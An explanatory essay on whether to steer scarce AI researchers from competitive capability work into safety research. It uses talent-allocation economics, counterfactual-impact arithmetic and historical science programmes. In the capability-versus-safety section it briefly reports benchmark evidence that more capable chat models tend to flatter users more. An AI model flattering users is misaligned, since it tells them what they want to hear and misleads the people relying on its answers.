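# Directing scarce technical talent toward AI safety instead of competitive AI development

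## What does it mean to direct talent toward a problem?

Directing technical talent toward AI safety means getting some of the people who can do advanced research on artificial intelligence (AI) to work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, when they would otherwise have made those systems more powerful. Few people can do this research, and much of the demand for them comes from *frontier companies*, which train the most capable general AI models and can usually outbid a university, a charity or a government agency. Investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Whether anyone should try to shift that balance by moving people is partly a question about AI and partly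 an old question in economics, where *talent allocation* means how a society's most able workers divide among occupations, employers and problems.

### Private and social returns

The *private return* to a worker's effort is what the worker and the employer together earn from it. The *social return* is what the effort adds for everyone, after subtracting what other people lose. A chemist who invents a better fertiliser may grow rich while farmers get most of the gain, which makes the social return larger than the private one. The social return can also be much smaller. If a company improves its chatbot and wins a million subscribers, nearly all of them from a competitor, most of its new revenue is revenue the competitor has lost.

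Economists call the part of a firm's gain that comes at its rivals' expense *business stealing*. Despite the name, it is usually legal, and the firm's product may really be better. When business stealing accounts for the whole gain, the effort is *zero-sum competition*, and the total does not grow however hard everyone works.

Research also has an effect in the other direction, the *technology spillover*, which is the benefit one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. In *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated both effects using data that track US firms over time. They classified firms by the technologies they work on and, separately, by the markets they sell in, to tell which firms learn from each other and which compete for customers. The spillover effect was much larger, and the gross social return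 to research and development was at least twice the private return. The average research project in a US firm therefore seems to earn the firm less than it is worth to society, so an argument for moving people out of a particular kind of research has to show that this kind is an exception.

### Baumol and the rules of the game

People choose work partly for its pay, and pay follows the private return, so the best-rewarded work may add little to society. In *Entrepreneurship*, the economist William Baumol (1990) disputed the common view that economies stagnate when the spirit of enterprise fades. He defined entrepreneurs broadly, as people who are "ingenious and creative" in adding to their own wealth, power and prestige. He argued that every society has such people, but that the structure of rewards, which he called the "rules of the game", varies between places and periods and steers them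 into productive, unproductive or destructive work.

Productive work, such as industrial innovation, adds to a society's wealth. Unproductive work includes much of what economists call rent seeking, which is winning a larger share of existing wealth, for example through a lawsuit or a royal grant of monopoly. Destructive work reduces total wealth, as when a medieval baron seized his neighbour's castle by force. The barons' society was inventive, but its ingenuity went into war, producing stone castles with round towers, better armour and the crossbow.

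Baumol's first long case is ancient Rome, where a man of standing could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or public office. Cicero, by reputation an honest governor, finished his term in Cilicia with legitimate profits of 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times the yearly income he once said would support a life of luxury. Freed slaves, who carried a social stigma for life, did most of the work in trade and industry. Alexandria, the empire's centre of invention, had a working steam engine and used it to open and close the doors of a temple. Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but historians find little evidence that it was used much before the third century AD. The same machine spread widely in medieval Europe, where industry had come to pay better, and by the early fourteenth century there were 68 mills along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris.

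In imperial China, the main rewards went to people who passed the state examinations, which dealt heavily with Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Under the Sung dynasty, the examinations took place every three years, and only several hundred candidates nationwide passed each time. Families spent years and large sums preparing their sons. Those who passed often gained high office, a social standing no merchant could buy, and income extracted from the people they governed. Successful merchants could expect the state to interfere with their businesses or take them over, and many put their profits into land and their sons' schooling for the examinations. China had paper, gunpowder and elaborate water clocks, but on Baumol's reading of the historians, industry did not flourish as it might have.

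Baumol did not claim to have proved his hypothesis. His cases come from secondary sources, historians dispute many of them, and a correlation across a handful of civilisations could have other causes. One rival explanation for the idle Roman mills is the abundance of slaves. Baumol answered that slaves cost money to feed, so landowners who ignored cheaper water power were making themselves poorer, though he allowed that they may have managed their estates badly. Causation could also run the other way, since a stagnant economy offers few rewards for industry. Still, Baumol credits Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny with reaching the same hypothesis independently.

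Two details of Baumol's argument matter for AI research. First, rewards include prestige as well as money, and in Rome the loss of prestige outweighed the profits of trade. Second, a change in the rules can work without changing anyone's mind, because people suited to the old rules may drop out while others suited to the new ones come forward. Baumol thought this made policy more hopeful, since a government can change rewards much faster than it can change what people want. His examples include England's Monopolies Act of 1624, which cut back the royal grants that courtiers had pursued, and Japan's rule that a firm must get official permission, which the authorities rarely give, before suing a rival on antitrust grounds.

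### Safety research and capability research

Applying this to AI requires distinguishing capability research from safety research. *Capability research* is meant to make AI systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply. *Safety research* is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to behave as its designers intend), interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies) and security (protecting systems against attack and misuse).

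Both definitions classify work by its purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) do the same in *What Is AI Safety?*, arguing that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Their definition is broader than the one many safety researchers use, since it covers bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophe, and they report that the field has reached no consensus on its boundary. Bengio and colleagues include only technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and leave out policy research. Any count of the field in *full-time equivalents* (FTE, where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time) depends on which work is included.

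Research meant to improve safety can also make AI systems more capable, however. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, pointed out that a researcher can raise a model's safety score simply by improving its general ability. They called this gain in general ability from safety research a "capabilities externality"; a plainer name is *capability side effect*. Their main example is training models on human preferences. People prefer competent answers, so a model trained to please them gets better at summarising, answering questions and writing code. Capability research also benefits safety. Pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, makes models more robust as well as more accurate. They advised researchers to measure and report a method's effects on both safety and general ability.

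Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made a measurement of this kind in *Safetywashing* for safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to track progress. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on the dimension along which the models' results on 12 tests of general ability varied most. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking on capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

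Scores on several well-known safety benchmarks rose with general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral understanding, 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which scores conversation by standards close to human preference. TruthfulQA scores correlated even more strongly with the amount of *compute* (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models) used in training. A benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of −66.8%. More capable models tended to flatter users more, so progress on sycophancy would have needed work beyond making models bigger. These models date from 2024, and the exact figures have surely changed. The result also concerns the tests more than the research. If a benchmark's scores rise with capability, a higher score can't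 show that safety work achieved anything, but it doesn't show that the work achieved nothing either.

Commercial interest makes it even harder to separate safety work from competitive development. Bengio and colleagues note that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A researcher who resolves those doubts by making agents safer also helps to sell them. Other safety techniques reduce capability, an effect called the "safety tax", and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes that developers adopt a technique more readily when this tax is low. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that follows its user closely will do so even when the user is malicious.

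*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a simple model with two quantities. The *safety range* is the level of capability that a developer could handle safely, and the *capability frontier* is the level it has reached. Deployment is safe only while the safety range is above the frontier. In this model, safety research that also advances capabilities can still help, but the capability gain must be subtracted from the safety gain. Work that raises both by the same amount leaves the safety margin unchanged.

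### One engineer and her possible posts

A person's *counterfactual impact* in a job is the difference between what happens when she takes it and what would have happened without her. This is not the same as the work she does in the job. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to illustrate this with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, most of which somebody else would probably have performed if she had chosen another career. The difference can even be negative, as in 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, where a bystander pushes the paramedics aside, revives the patient and damages his spine.

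In an example with invented numbers, an engineer at a frontier company adds $2.0m a year to her employer's profit, before her salary. Of this, $1.5m comes from rivals, so society gains $0.5m. She resigns, and the company hires someone 80% as good at the same salary. The replacement adds $1.6m to profit, of which $1.2m comes from rivals, so society gains $0.4m. Her departure costs the employer $0.4m a year but society only $0.1m, because rivals keep the other $0.3m.

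Now suppose she moves to a safety post where her work is worth $1.0m a year to society, with no business stealing. (Nobody knows how to price safety research like this; the figure is there only for the arithmetic.)

| Post | Social value with her | Social value without her | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering post | $0.5m | $0.4m | $0.1m |
| Safety post that would stay empty | $1.0m | $0 | $1.0m |
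| Safety post with a second candidate 80% as good | $1.0m | $0.8m | $0.2m |

If the safety post would otherwise have stayed empty, her move is worth $0.9m a year to society. If the second candidate would have filled it, her move is worth $0.1m, and if that candidate were 90% as good as she is, it would be worth nothing. The result depends far more on who else is available than on how much business stealing her old job involved.

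Some people are hard to replace. 80,000 Hours withdrew the simple version of its replaceability argument, and apologised for it, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Employers often cannot find a suitable substitute at the same salary, and the top candidate may be much better than the next. If the frontier company could not fill her post at all, her leaving would cost it the full $2.0m and society $0.5m.

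The sums also omit gains to customers who switch to a better product and to firms that learn from the company's research, since neither company's profit includes them. Counting these gains would raise the social value of her old job, while counting harm to third parties would lower it. Suppose her engineering also causes $1.0m a year of expected harm to people outside the company, in proportion to output. Her work then costs society $0.5m on balance and her replacement's costs $0.4m, so her resignation improves matters by $0.1m. Because the improvement is small, she might excuse staying on the grounds that someone else would do the job anyway. 80,000 Hours rejects this excuse, partly because half of a large harm is still large, and partly because most moral theories that do not judge acts by consequences alone forbid harming someone even if the harm would have happened anyway.

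The hardest omission to correct is the job that the replacement leaves. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the comparison with a single substitute because filling one vacancy opens another, starting a chain of moves. If the frontier company hires its new engineer from a safety team, safety research has gained one person and lost one. The chain can also help safety research. A candidate who loses the safety post to the engineer who left the company may take another safety post, in which case the field gains a whole researcher and the $0.2m in the table is too low.

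### What the case for redirecting talent needs

An argument for redirecting talent toward AI safety fails unless it establishes that allocation matters, that someone can change it, and that the new work is worth more than the old.

Where talented people work matters only to the extent that they are hard to replace. If every company and every safety team had an equally good candidate in reserve, it would make no difference when someone moved from one to the other.

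Baumol's cases suggest that rewards redirect able people over generations, but they do not show that a government grant or a *fellowship* (a paid programme of some months that trains newcomers under a mentor, often as a way into a job) can do so within a few years.

Whether the new work is worth more depends on the size of its capability side effect and on how much the old work contributed. The engineer gave up little because three-quarters of her output was taken from rivals. If her old job instead had the ratio that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found for corporate research as a whole, a social return of twice the private one, it was worth $4.0m a year to society, and her resignation would cost society $0.8m. Moving to the empty safety post would still produce a net gain of $0.2m, but moving to the post with a good second candidate would produce a net loss.

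## Does it matter to a society where its ablest people work?

Baumol's cases suggest that rewards influence what work able people do, but they don't measure how much a society loses when its ablest people do work that adds little. Economists have tried to estimate this loss using growth models, comparisons between countries, and the records of universities that suddenly lost scientists. Their estimates differ widely, partly because some studies cover everyone with a university degree and others cover a few eminent researchers.

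### Why ability pays most where it scales

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argued in *The Allocation of Talent* that people with general gifts, such as intelligence and energy, choose the occupation in which being slightly better than the next person pays the most. Such people could rise to the top as entrepreneurs, lawyers, officials or speculators, whereas someone with a more specialized gift, such as a great singer, can earn far more by using it than in any other job.

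Able people can earn more in occupations with a large market. The tenth-best tennis player, for example, has more paying spectators than the best volleyball player. Able people can also earn more when they can easily spread their advantage over a large volume of work. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, while an inventor can put her idea into a product and sell it to everyone. Earnings also depend on how much of the gain the person can keep.

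In their model, each person has an ability A, which runs from 1 up to some maximum. A worker earns wA, where w is the wage for one unit of ability. An entrepreneur who hires workers with a combined ability of H makes a profit of

y = s × A × F(H) − w × H

Here s is the level of technology, which everyone shares, and F(H) is a production function that rises more slowly as the firm gets bigger. Ability multiplies the firm's output but not its wage bill. Suppose an entrepreneur of ability 1 pays $60 in wages, produces $100 of goods and keeps $40. Someone with twice the ability produces $200 with the same staff and keeps $140, which is 3.5 times as much. If both were workers, she would earn only twice as much. She will also hire more people, because each produces more under her, and this widens the gap further. In equilibrium, everyone above a certain ability runs a firm and everyone below it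 works for wages.

Growth in the model comes from imitation. The level of technology in each period is last period's level multiplied by the ability of last period's best entrepreneur, because everyone can now copy what she did. If her ability is 1.03, the economy grows by 3% per period. She earns nothing from the later growth, so all of it is a technology spillover.

Murphy and colleagues then split the economy into two industries, one of which lets firms grow larger before returns diminish. All of the ablest people enter that industry. The best of them advances its technology, but the second best adds nothing to its growth, since others copy only the best method. He enters anyway because he can win a profitable share of a large market. In the other industry, others would have copied his method, so society would do better if the two of them worked in different industries.

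The assumption that one person determines an industry's progress is extreme. Murphy and colleagues argued that the inefficiency remains under milder assumptions, such as progress depending on average ability, because the pursuit of profit does not make bunching optimal. They conceded that able people may be more inventive around each other, which would justify some bunching, and that the loss is smaller when people are especially suited to one field.

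Booms can make an industry more attractive to talented people. When technology improves in an industry that cannot quickly add new firms, the ablest people gain the most from joining, and they then improve the technology further. Murphy and colleagues suggested that this might explain the rapid progress of US financial services in the 1980s, after deregulation.

### How rent seeking slows growth

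The last version of the model adds rent seekers, who take a fixed share of entrepreneurs' profits through bribes, fees and taxes. How much each rent seeker gets depends on her ability and the size of her staff, relative to those of other rent seekers. Here too, rewards rise more than proportionally with ability. The ablest people therefore choose whichever activity is easier to expand.

If production is easier to expand than rent seeking, the ablest people still run firms and the growth rate does not change. But society is poorer at each date, because rent seekers employ people who could have produced something and some would-be entrepreneurs give up. If rent seeking is easier to expand, it attracts the ablest people, and growth slows to a rate set by the ability of the best remaining entrepreneur. Suppose the highest ability is 1.03, but everyone above 1.02 seeks rents. The economy grows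 by 2% a year instead of 3%, and after 50 years it is 2.7 times its original size instead of 4.4 times.

When rent seekers can take a smaller share, some of them switch to production. The least able switch first, but they are still abler than any existing entrepreneur, so growth speeds up. The ablest person switches last because she has the biggest advantage in rent seeking. If this is right, a modest change in rewards can be worthwhile, but it will not move the most exceptional people.

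Murphy and colleagues thought that rent seeking had rewarded able people better than production in most countries and periods. A successful innovator wins part of a market for some time, while a rent seeker may capture part of a country's existing wealth. Officials with wide discretion can take more without facing the limits on credit and licences that hold back a firm, and they can keep most of what they take. In India, people had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for posts controlling irrigation water that was supposed to be free. In the United States, a trader or litigator can easily prove what she earned for her employer, but an inventor in a large manufacturing company works in a team and often cannot. Slow growth then makes matters worse by lowering the return to inventing new products.

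They also admitted that the line between productive work and rent seeking is too sharp. Financial traders make prices more accurate, although most of their gains come from less astute traders. Entrepreneurs improve technology, but they also take profits from competitors. An engineer at a frontier AI company does some of both, and the argument about rent seeking applies to her only to the extent that her pay reflects business taken from competitors.

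The argument about two industries is more useful for AI safety because it doesn't depend on calling anyone's work unproductive. If frontier companies attract nearly all of the best researchers, some of those researchers could contribute more in a neglected field, even though their current work is valuable. The size of the gain depends on whether they would still be outstanding in the new field.

### Engineers, lawyers and economic growth

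Murphy and colleagues could not observe directly where talented people went, so they used students' choice of subject. They took the share of college students enrolled in engineering in 1970 as a measure of talent going into entrepreneurship, and the share enrolled in law as a measure of talent going into rent seeking. They compared growth in real gross domestic product (GDP) per person between 1970 and 1985 across 91 countries. They repeated the analysis for the 55 countries with at least 10,000 college students, where study abroad was less likely to distort the figures.

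| Estimated effect on annual growth | 91 countries | 55 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering share, allowing for 1960 income | 0.054 (0.027) | 0.125 (0.037) |
| Law share, allowing for 1960 income | −0.031 (0.025) | −0.065 (0.049) |
| Engineering share, with further controls | −0.010 (0.023) | 0.054 (0.034) |
| Law share, with further controls | −0.024 (0.020) | −0.078 (0.040) |

A coefficient of 0.054 means a country with an extra 10 percentage points of its students in engineering, roughly double the average, grew about 0.5 percentage points faster per year. The same increase in law students was associated with growth about 0.3 points slower. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, and neither law estimate in the simpler analysis passes that test.

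When the regression also controls for private investment, primary-school enrolment, government consumption, and the number of revolutions and coups, the engineering effect disappears in the full sample and falls by more than half in the smaller one. The law effect changes less, and in the smaller sample it is close to statistically significant.

Murphy and colleagues did not treat these estimates as causal. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to school, and they wrote that "some countries just do things right". Good conditions for industry may produce both growth and engineers, in which case steering more students into engineering would achieve little. Enrolment is also a crude measure of talent, since it does not capture how able the students were, and lawyers do different jobs in different countries. The students of 1970 were only a small part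 of the workforce over the next 15 years, so their choices may matter mainly as a sign of which careers looked attractive at the time.

### High pay in finance

Critics of the financial industry make a similar complaint about bankers. In 2006 Vivek Wadhwa told the US Congress that 30–40% of Duke University's master's students in engineering management were taking jobs outside engineering, as investment bankers or management consultants. If finance pays more than it contributes, such choices could leave other industries short of talent.

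D'Acunto and Frésard (2019), in *Finance, Talent Allocation, and Growth*, looked for this effect in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005. Twenty were European, and the others were Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Their data came from WORLD-KLEMS, a database that puts national statistics on pay, employment and output into a common form. They divided each economy into 13 sectors and counted workers with a university degree as skilled. In the average sector, 16.6% of workers met that definition.

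Bankers might be highly paid because they have become more useful to everyone else, so high pay alone does not prove that finance takes more than it gives. D'Acunto and Frésard therefore measured how fast skilled workers' pay in finance had grown relative to skilled pay in the whole economy, then subtracted the growth in finance's relative value added per skilled worker. Value added is the value of a sector's output minus what it buys from other sectors. If relative pay rose by 30% over five years and relative value added by 10%, the gap would be 20 percentage points. They used a widening gap as a sign that the private return to working in finance was growing faster than the social return.

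They then compared each sector in each country with the same sector in other years, after removing trends common to all countries. A typical increase in the gap (one standard deviation, or about 24 points) went with a fall of 0.55 percentage points in the share of skilled workers outside finance, or about 3% of the average share. In the fifth of cases where the gap was widest, the share was about 1.5 percentage points (9% of the average) lower than where the gap was narrowest. The United States was never among those extreme cases.

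The losses were larger in sectors that did more research, as the critics had feared. Yet D'Acunto and Frésard found no sign of damage to the economy as a whole. Wider gaps did not predict slower growth in GDP or in the output and productivity of other sectors. Countries with wider gaps did not have fewer patents, scientific articles or science and engineering graduates, and their spending on research and development was, if anything, slightly higher. The 2018 version of the paper, published by the CESifo research network, had reached the same conclusion.

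Studies of narrower effects have found more harm. D'Acunto and Frésard cite work by Gupta and Hacamo, who found that US engineers were more likely to enter finance when the local financial sector was growing, and less likely to produce patents. Kneer found that financial liberalisation held back skill-intensive manufacturing. These results may be compatible with the national ones, because local studies measure the loss to engineering but can miss gains that follow from it. An engineer who joins a venture capital firm leaves engineering, but she may then recognise and fund good inventors whom other investors would have turned down.

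There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the lack of damage, however. D'Acunto and Frésard argue that their data were good enough to show an effect because they showed the movement of graduates. But a method that can detect a 3% fall in the share of graduates may still miss the much smaller change in growth that results from it. The estimated movement was also three times as large when they gave more weight to bigger economies. Their pay data leave out stock options and business owners' earnings, so they miss much of what hedge fund partners make. And banks that collude to raise fees increase finance's measured value added without providing a better service, which would hide some of the gap.

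The most important limitation for AI is that a university degree is a weak sign of exceptional talent. D'Acunto and Frésard reply that if losing a few pivotal people from other industries had harmed growth, the harm would have appeared in the growth figures anyway. That is true only if the harm was large enough to stand out from everything else that affects a country's income over a few years. They do not claim to have measured a causal effect or shown that high pay in finance is good for society.

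Repeating the test for other sectors showed a similar movement of graduates only for real estate. Higher pay therefore does not reliably draw skilled workers out of the rest of the economy, and finance seems unusual. The data end in 2005, so they cannot show whether AI companies are unusual in the same way.

### Barriers to skilled occupations

The effects are much larger when whole groups of people gain access to work they are good at. White men made up 94% of US doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job she could get was as a legal secretary. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much the US economy gained as such barriers fell.

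They used a model in which people choose the occupation that suits them best, given their talents, preferences and the obstacles they face. It allows for three reasons why women and black men might have stayed out of an occupation. Employers might have discriminated against them, which the model treats as a tax on their earnings. Training might have been harder or more expensive for them to get. Or they might have wanted the work less, perhaps because of social norms.

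Wages help distinguish these explanations. If women had avoided law because they disliked it, law firms would have had to pay more to attract them. Poor schooling affects a generation throughout its working life, whereas discrimination by employers affects people of all ages at once. The model can therefore separate the two by following pay as people get older. The whole calculation depends on the assumption that innate talent in each group, relative to white men, did not change between 1960 and 2010.

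In the main version of the model, these changes account for about two-fifths of the growth in US market output per person over the 50 years. Falling barriers to education and training account for 36% of growth and falling discrimination by employers for 8%, while changes in occupational preferences explain little. If the model instead assumes that people differ only in their preferences and not in their abilities, the total drops to about one-fifth. In an earlier version of the paper, Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2013) attributed 15–20% of growth in output per worker to these changes.

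Even the lowest of these figures is large, but it comes from changes in the lives of millions of people over half a century. Part of the gain came from women moving out of unpaid work at home, which is not counted in market output. Better access to training also made people more productive, as well as moving them between jobs. Moving a few thousand researchers between employers could not have an effect of this kind.

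Hsieh and colleagues also value work very differently from Murphy and colleagues. When a talented woman becomes a lawyer, the Hsieh model counts what the market pays for her work as a gain in output. Murphy and colleagues' regressions on students treat law as rent seeking, so the same career choice would count against growth. In their model, shutting a minority out of rent seeking can even speed up growth, because the minority's ablest members start firms instead. Someone who uses Hsieh and colleagues' result to argue that talent allocation matters still has to decide which occupations are worth entering.

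### When scientists suddenly disappear

People usually change jobs for reasons such as a better offer or a failing project, which makes it hard to tell how much their absence matters. Sudden dismissals and deaths give cleaner evidence because they have little to do with how the research was going.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares science departments in German-speaking universities that lost many people or much of their space with departments that lost little. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933 onwards, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings.

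A department's output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure based on how much output normally varies) when it lost 10% of its scientists, but by only 0.05 when it lost 10% of its buildings and equipment. The departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals lasted. Losing a star scientist did much more damage than the average loss, because stars attract other successful scientists.

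For this last finding, Waldinger measured the loss to the departments. The loss to science as a whole must have been smaller. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their research abroad, and a scientist who does not join a department because its star has gone will probably work somewhere else. Similarly, if a famous researcher left a frontier company for a safety institute and several colleagues followed her, the institute would gain a team, but the value of the move would still depend on what the team had been doing before.

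The comparison between people and buildings may not carry over to AI either. Modern research often depends on equipment that is much harder to replace than a lecture hall, and large AI experiments need more compute than most institutions can afford. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) notes that economists have studied research equipment far less than researchers, partly because they tend to see it as replaceable. A brilliant safety researcher without compute may achieve less than these historical results suggest.

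In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the effect of losing individual scientists. They compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active with the co-authors of similar stars who had not died. After a star's death, co-authors published 5–8% less than they otherwise would have, adjusted for journal quality, and the decline was lasting. It seemed to depend more on whether a co-author and the star had worked on similar ideas than on whether they had worked in the same place.

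A loss of 5–8% per co-author is modest, but a star may have dozens of co-authors. The figure understates the star's counterfactual impact by leaving out the papers she would have written herself. It may also overstate that impact, because a study of co-authors cannot detect newcomers who take up her questions or enter her field after she leaves.

### A few exceptional people and a risk without a price

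The evidence on scientists is closer to the AI case than the evidence on national workforces, because so few people can do frontier research. If a few hundred of them moved into safety research, studies of GDP would not detect the effect, whether the move succeeded or failed. The weak results for finance are therefore a poor reason to dismiss directing talent toward AI safety, though they give more reason to doubt that moving large numbers of ordinary graduates from one well-paid industry to another would do much.

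But the studies of dismissals and deaths measure what happens when a field loses an established, exceptional person. Redirecting talent means asking such a person to start again in another field, or at least on another problem. Advantages such as general ability and a reputation that attracts colleagues will move with her, but others, such as knowledge of a particular topic and a network of collaborators, may not. Neither study followed scientists who switched fields, so neither shows how much of their value carries over.

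A deeper difficulty in applying these studies to AI safety is that they measure income, productivity, patents and publications, all of which capability research could raise. Suppose a new AI system adds $10 billion a year to a country's output but also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $20 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion a year, twice the gain. But in 999 years out of 1,000, the national accounts would record only the gain. A researcher who removed the danger would add nothing to measured growth in those years, and if she delayed the system to do it, she would appear to have reduced growth.

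Markets correct some neglect of a slow-moving industry. In Murphy and colleagues' two-industry model, the slower industry's product becomes relatively more expensive, which keeps profits there growing as fast as in the other industry. This correction doesn't extend to safety research that protects the public. Companies will pay for safety work that makes their own products more reliable, but nobody can sell bystanders a lower chance of catastrophe, so that protection has no price that could rise when too few people work on it.

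This is a reason to expect too little safety research, but the size of the shortfall depends on how likely the disaster is and how much another researcher would reduce that likelihood. Studies of economic growth and scientific output do not estimate either.

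## Can governments and funders move researchers onto a chosen problem?

A government or a charity can pay for a kind of protection that has no market price. Governments have moved scientists onto chosen problems by signing research contracts, announcing national missions, subsidising training and restricting industries that compete for the same people. It is usually easy to tell whether such a programme built what it set out to build, but much harder to tell how many researchers changed direction because of it or what they would have achieved otherwise.

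### Wartime contracts

In 1941 President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush, to develop weapons and medicines for the war. OSRD relied mainly on contracts with universities and companies, whose staff worked on military problems such as radar, the proximity fuse and penicillin.

During the Second World War, many scientists changed subject within months. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed microwave radar, recruited nuclear physicists who had never worked on radar. One of its leaders, Isidor Rabi, had spent the 1930s measuring the magnetic properties of atomic nuclei. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which funded the laboratory, had a stated military aim, and radar by itself was enough to count as a success on that measure.

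The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) affected American innovation long after World War II. Using data on every invention that OSRD funded, Gross and Sampat (2020) found in *America, Jump-started* that wartime research set off clusters of technology firms across the country, and that high-tech employment and entrepreneurship grew with them until at least the 1970s. They attribute this persistence to self-reinforcing growth and to the advantages that firms and skilled workers gain from being near one another. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently toward the technologies that OSRD had funded.

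That last finding matters most for AI safety, because it suggests that a temporary programme can change what a country's inventors work on for decades. But OSRD had an enormous budget, and it left firms and trained people behind when it closed. It also chose contractors that could deliver quickly, so the money tended to go to strong places that might have grown faster anyway. We also can't tell from patents where the inventors came from. A town's electronics patents may rise because its chemists took up electronics, because electronics engineers moved there, or because its university trained new ones.

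### The moon landing

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Congress established the space agency NASA within months, and in 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade. NASA did so in July 1969.

Advocates of public research often claim that the space programme also made the whole economy more innovative. Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested this claim in *Moonshot*, using manufacturing data that, according to the American Economic Association, run from 1947 to 1992. Simply comparing places with and without NASA contracts would mislead, because NASA gave contracts to places with capable firms, which might have prospered anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore used the rivalry with the Soviet Union in space technology to isolate spending that was a windfall for the places that received it.

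Research by NASA's contractors raised output, employment and investment in industries related to space, but had only a modest effect on the wider economy. Kantor and Whalley also checked whether places with contracts had gained at the expense of others. If an engineer moves from Ohio to Alabama for a NASA job, Alabama's gain is partly Ohio's loss, so adding up local gains would overstate the national gain. Migration was important, but too small to make the local and national estimates differ in this way.

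In an interview with Florida State University (2026), Kantor said that the Apollo programme's geopolitical benefits were real and its economic ones narrower than people assume. That is disappointing for someone who hopes to raise national income, but it matters less to a funder who wants researchers to solve a particular problem, since the effects appeared in the industries that NASA was paying. Apollo is good evidence that a government can build up a chosen field, though it does little to show that doing so pays for itself in growth.

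### Paying for training

Contracts and missions compete for existing researchers. Congress tried to increase their number with the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which it passed less than a year after Sputnik. The Act offered loans to college students and fellowships to graduate students, and it paid for better teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. Its stated aim was to give the country enough trained people for its defence.

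The number of scientists did rise. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, reports that scientists and engineers in research and development grew from about 0.3% of the US labour force in 1950 to about 0.8% in the late 1960s, with no strong trend after that. These figures do not isolate the Act's contribution, because the growth began eight years before it passed and the government was also creating jobs for scientists. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, describe a huge increase in federal research spending between 1956 and 1962. Better job prospects would have drawn some students into science without any loans. Measuring the effect of the loans and fellowships would require comparing students who received them with similar students who did not.

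Romer nevertheless thought that governments should return to policies of this kind, because he doubted that universities would train more scientists just because employers wanted them. Students often could not find out how much they would earn with a science degree. His research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for their graduates' salaries, and none supplied any, whereas seven of ten business schools included salaries in the first packet they sent.

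Universities also discouraged students who had already chosen science. Among white students entering American colleges, 12% planned to major in natural sciences and 9% in engineering, but only 8% of those graduating had natural science degrees and 5% had engineering degrees. Harsher grading may have been one reason. At 21 selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses received an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Romer suspected that science departments kept standards high partly to limit their teaching loads, while other departments used generous grades to attract students.

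When universities offered more doctoral places, foreign students filled many of them. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens earning doctorates in natural sciences and engineering rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 a year, while the number of foreign students earning them doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Immigration can therefore relieve a national shortage faster than domestic education. It does less for a worldwide shortage, since another country loses the researcher.

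Romer's best example of success is computer science, which the US government helped to establish as an academic discipline in the 1960s. He wrote that the estimated benefits were still growing forty years later. The case is encouraging for anyone trying to build a new field such as AI safety, but results would take a long time, since a doctorate alone takes four to eight years. Graduates also choose their own employers, so subsidizing machine learning training might produce more staff for frontier companies. A fellowship in AI safety avoids part of this problem because the funder chooses the topic as well as the person, though the person can still leave afterwards.

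### China's science programmes and internet curbs

The Chinese government can influence what students study and which industries employ them. Under the Strong Foundation Plan, announced in January 2020, leading universities admit gifted students to basic subjects such as mathematics and physics. The 2021 five-year plan set a target of spending more than 8% of all research and development funds on basic research by 2025, with the stated purpose of strengthening Chinese science and reducing the country's dependence on foreign technology. Official figures show that the share rose from about 6% in 2020 to about 7% in 2024. These figures measure spending and do not show how many researchers changed what they worked on.

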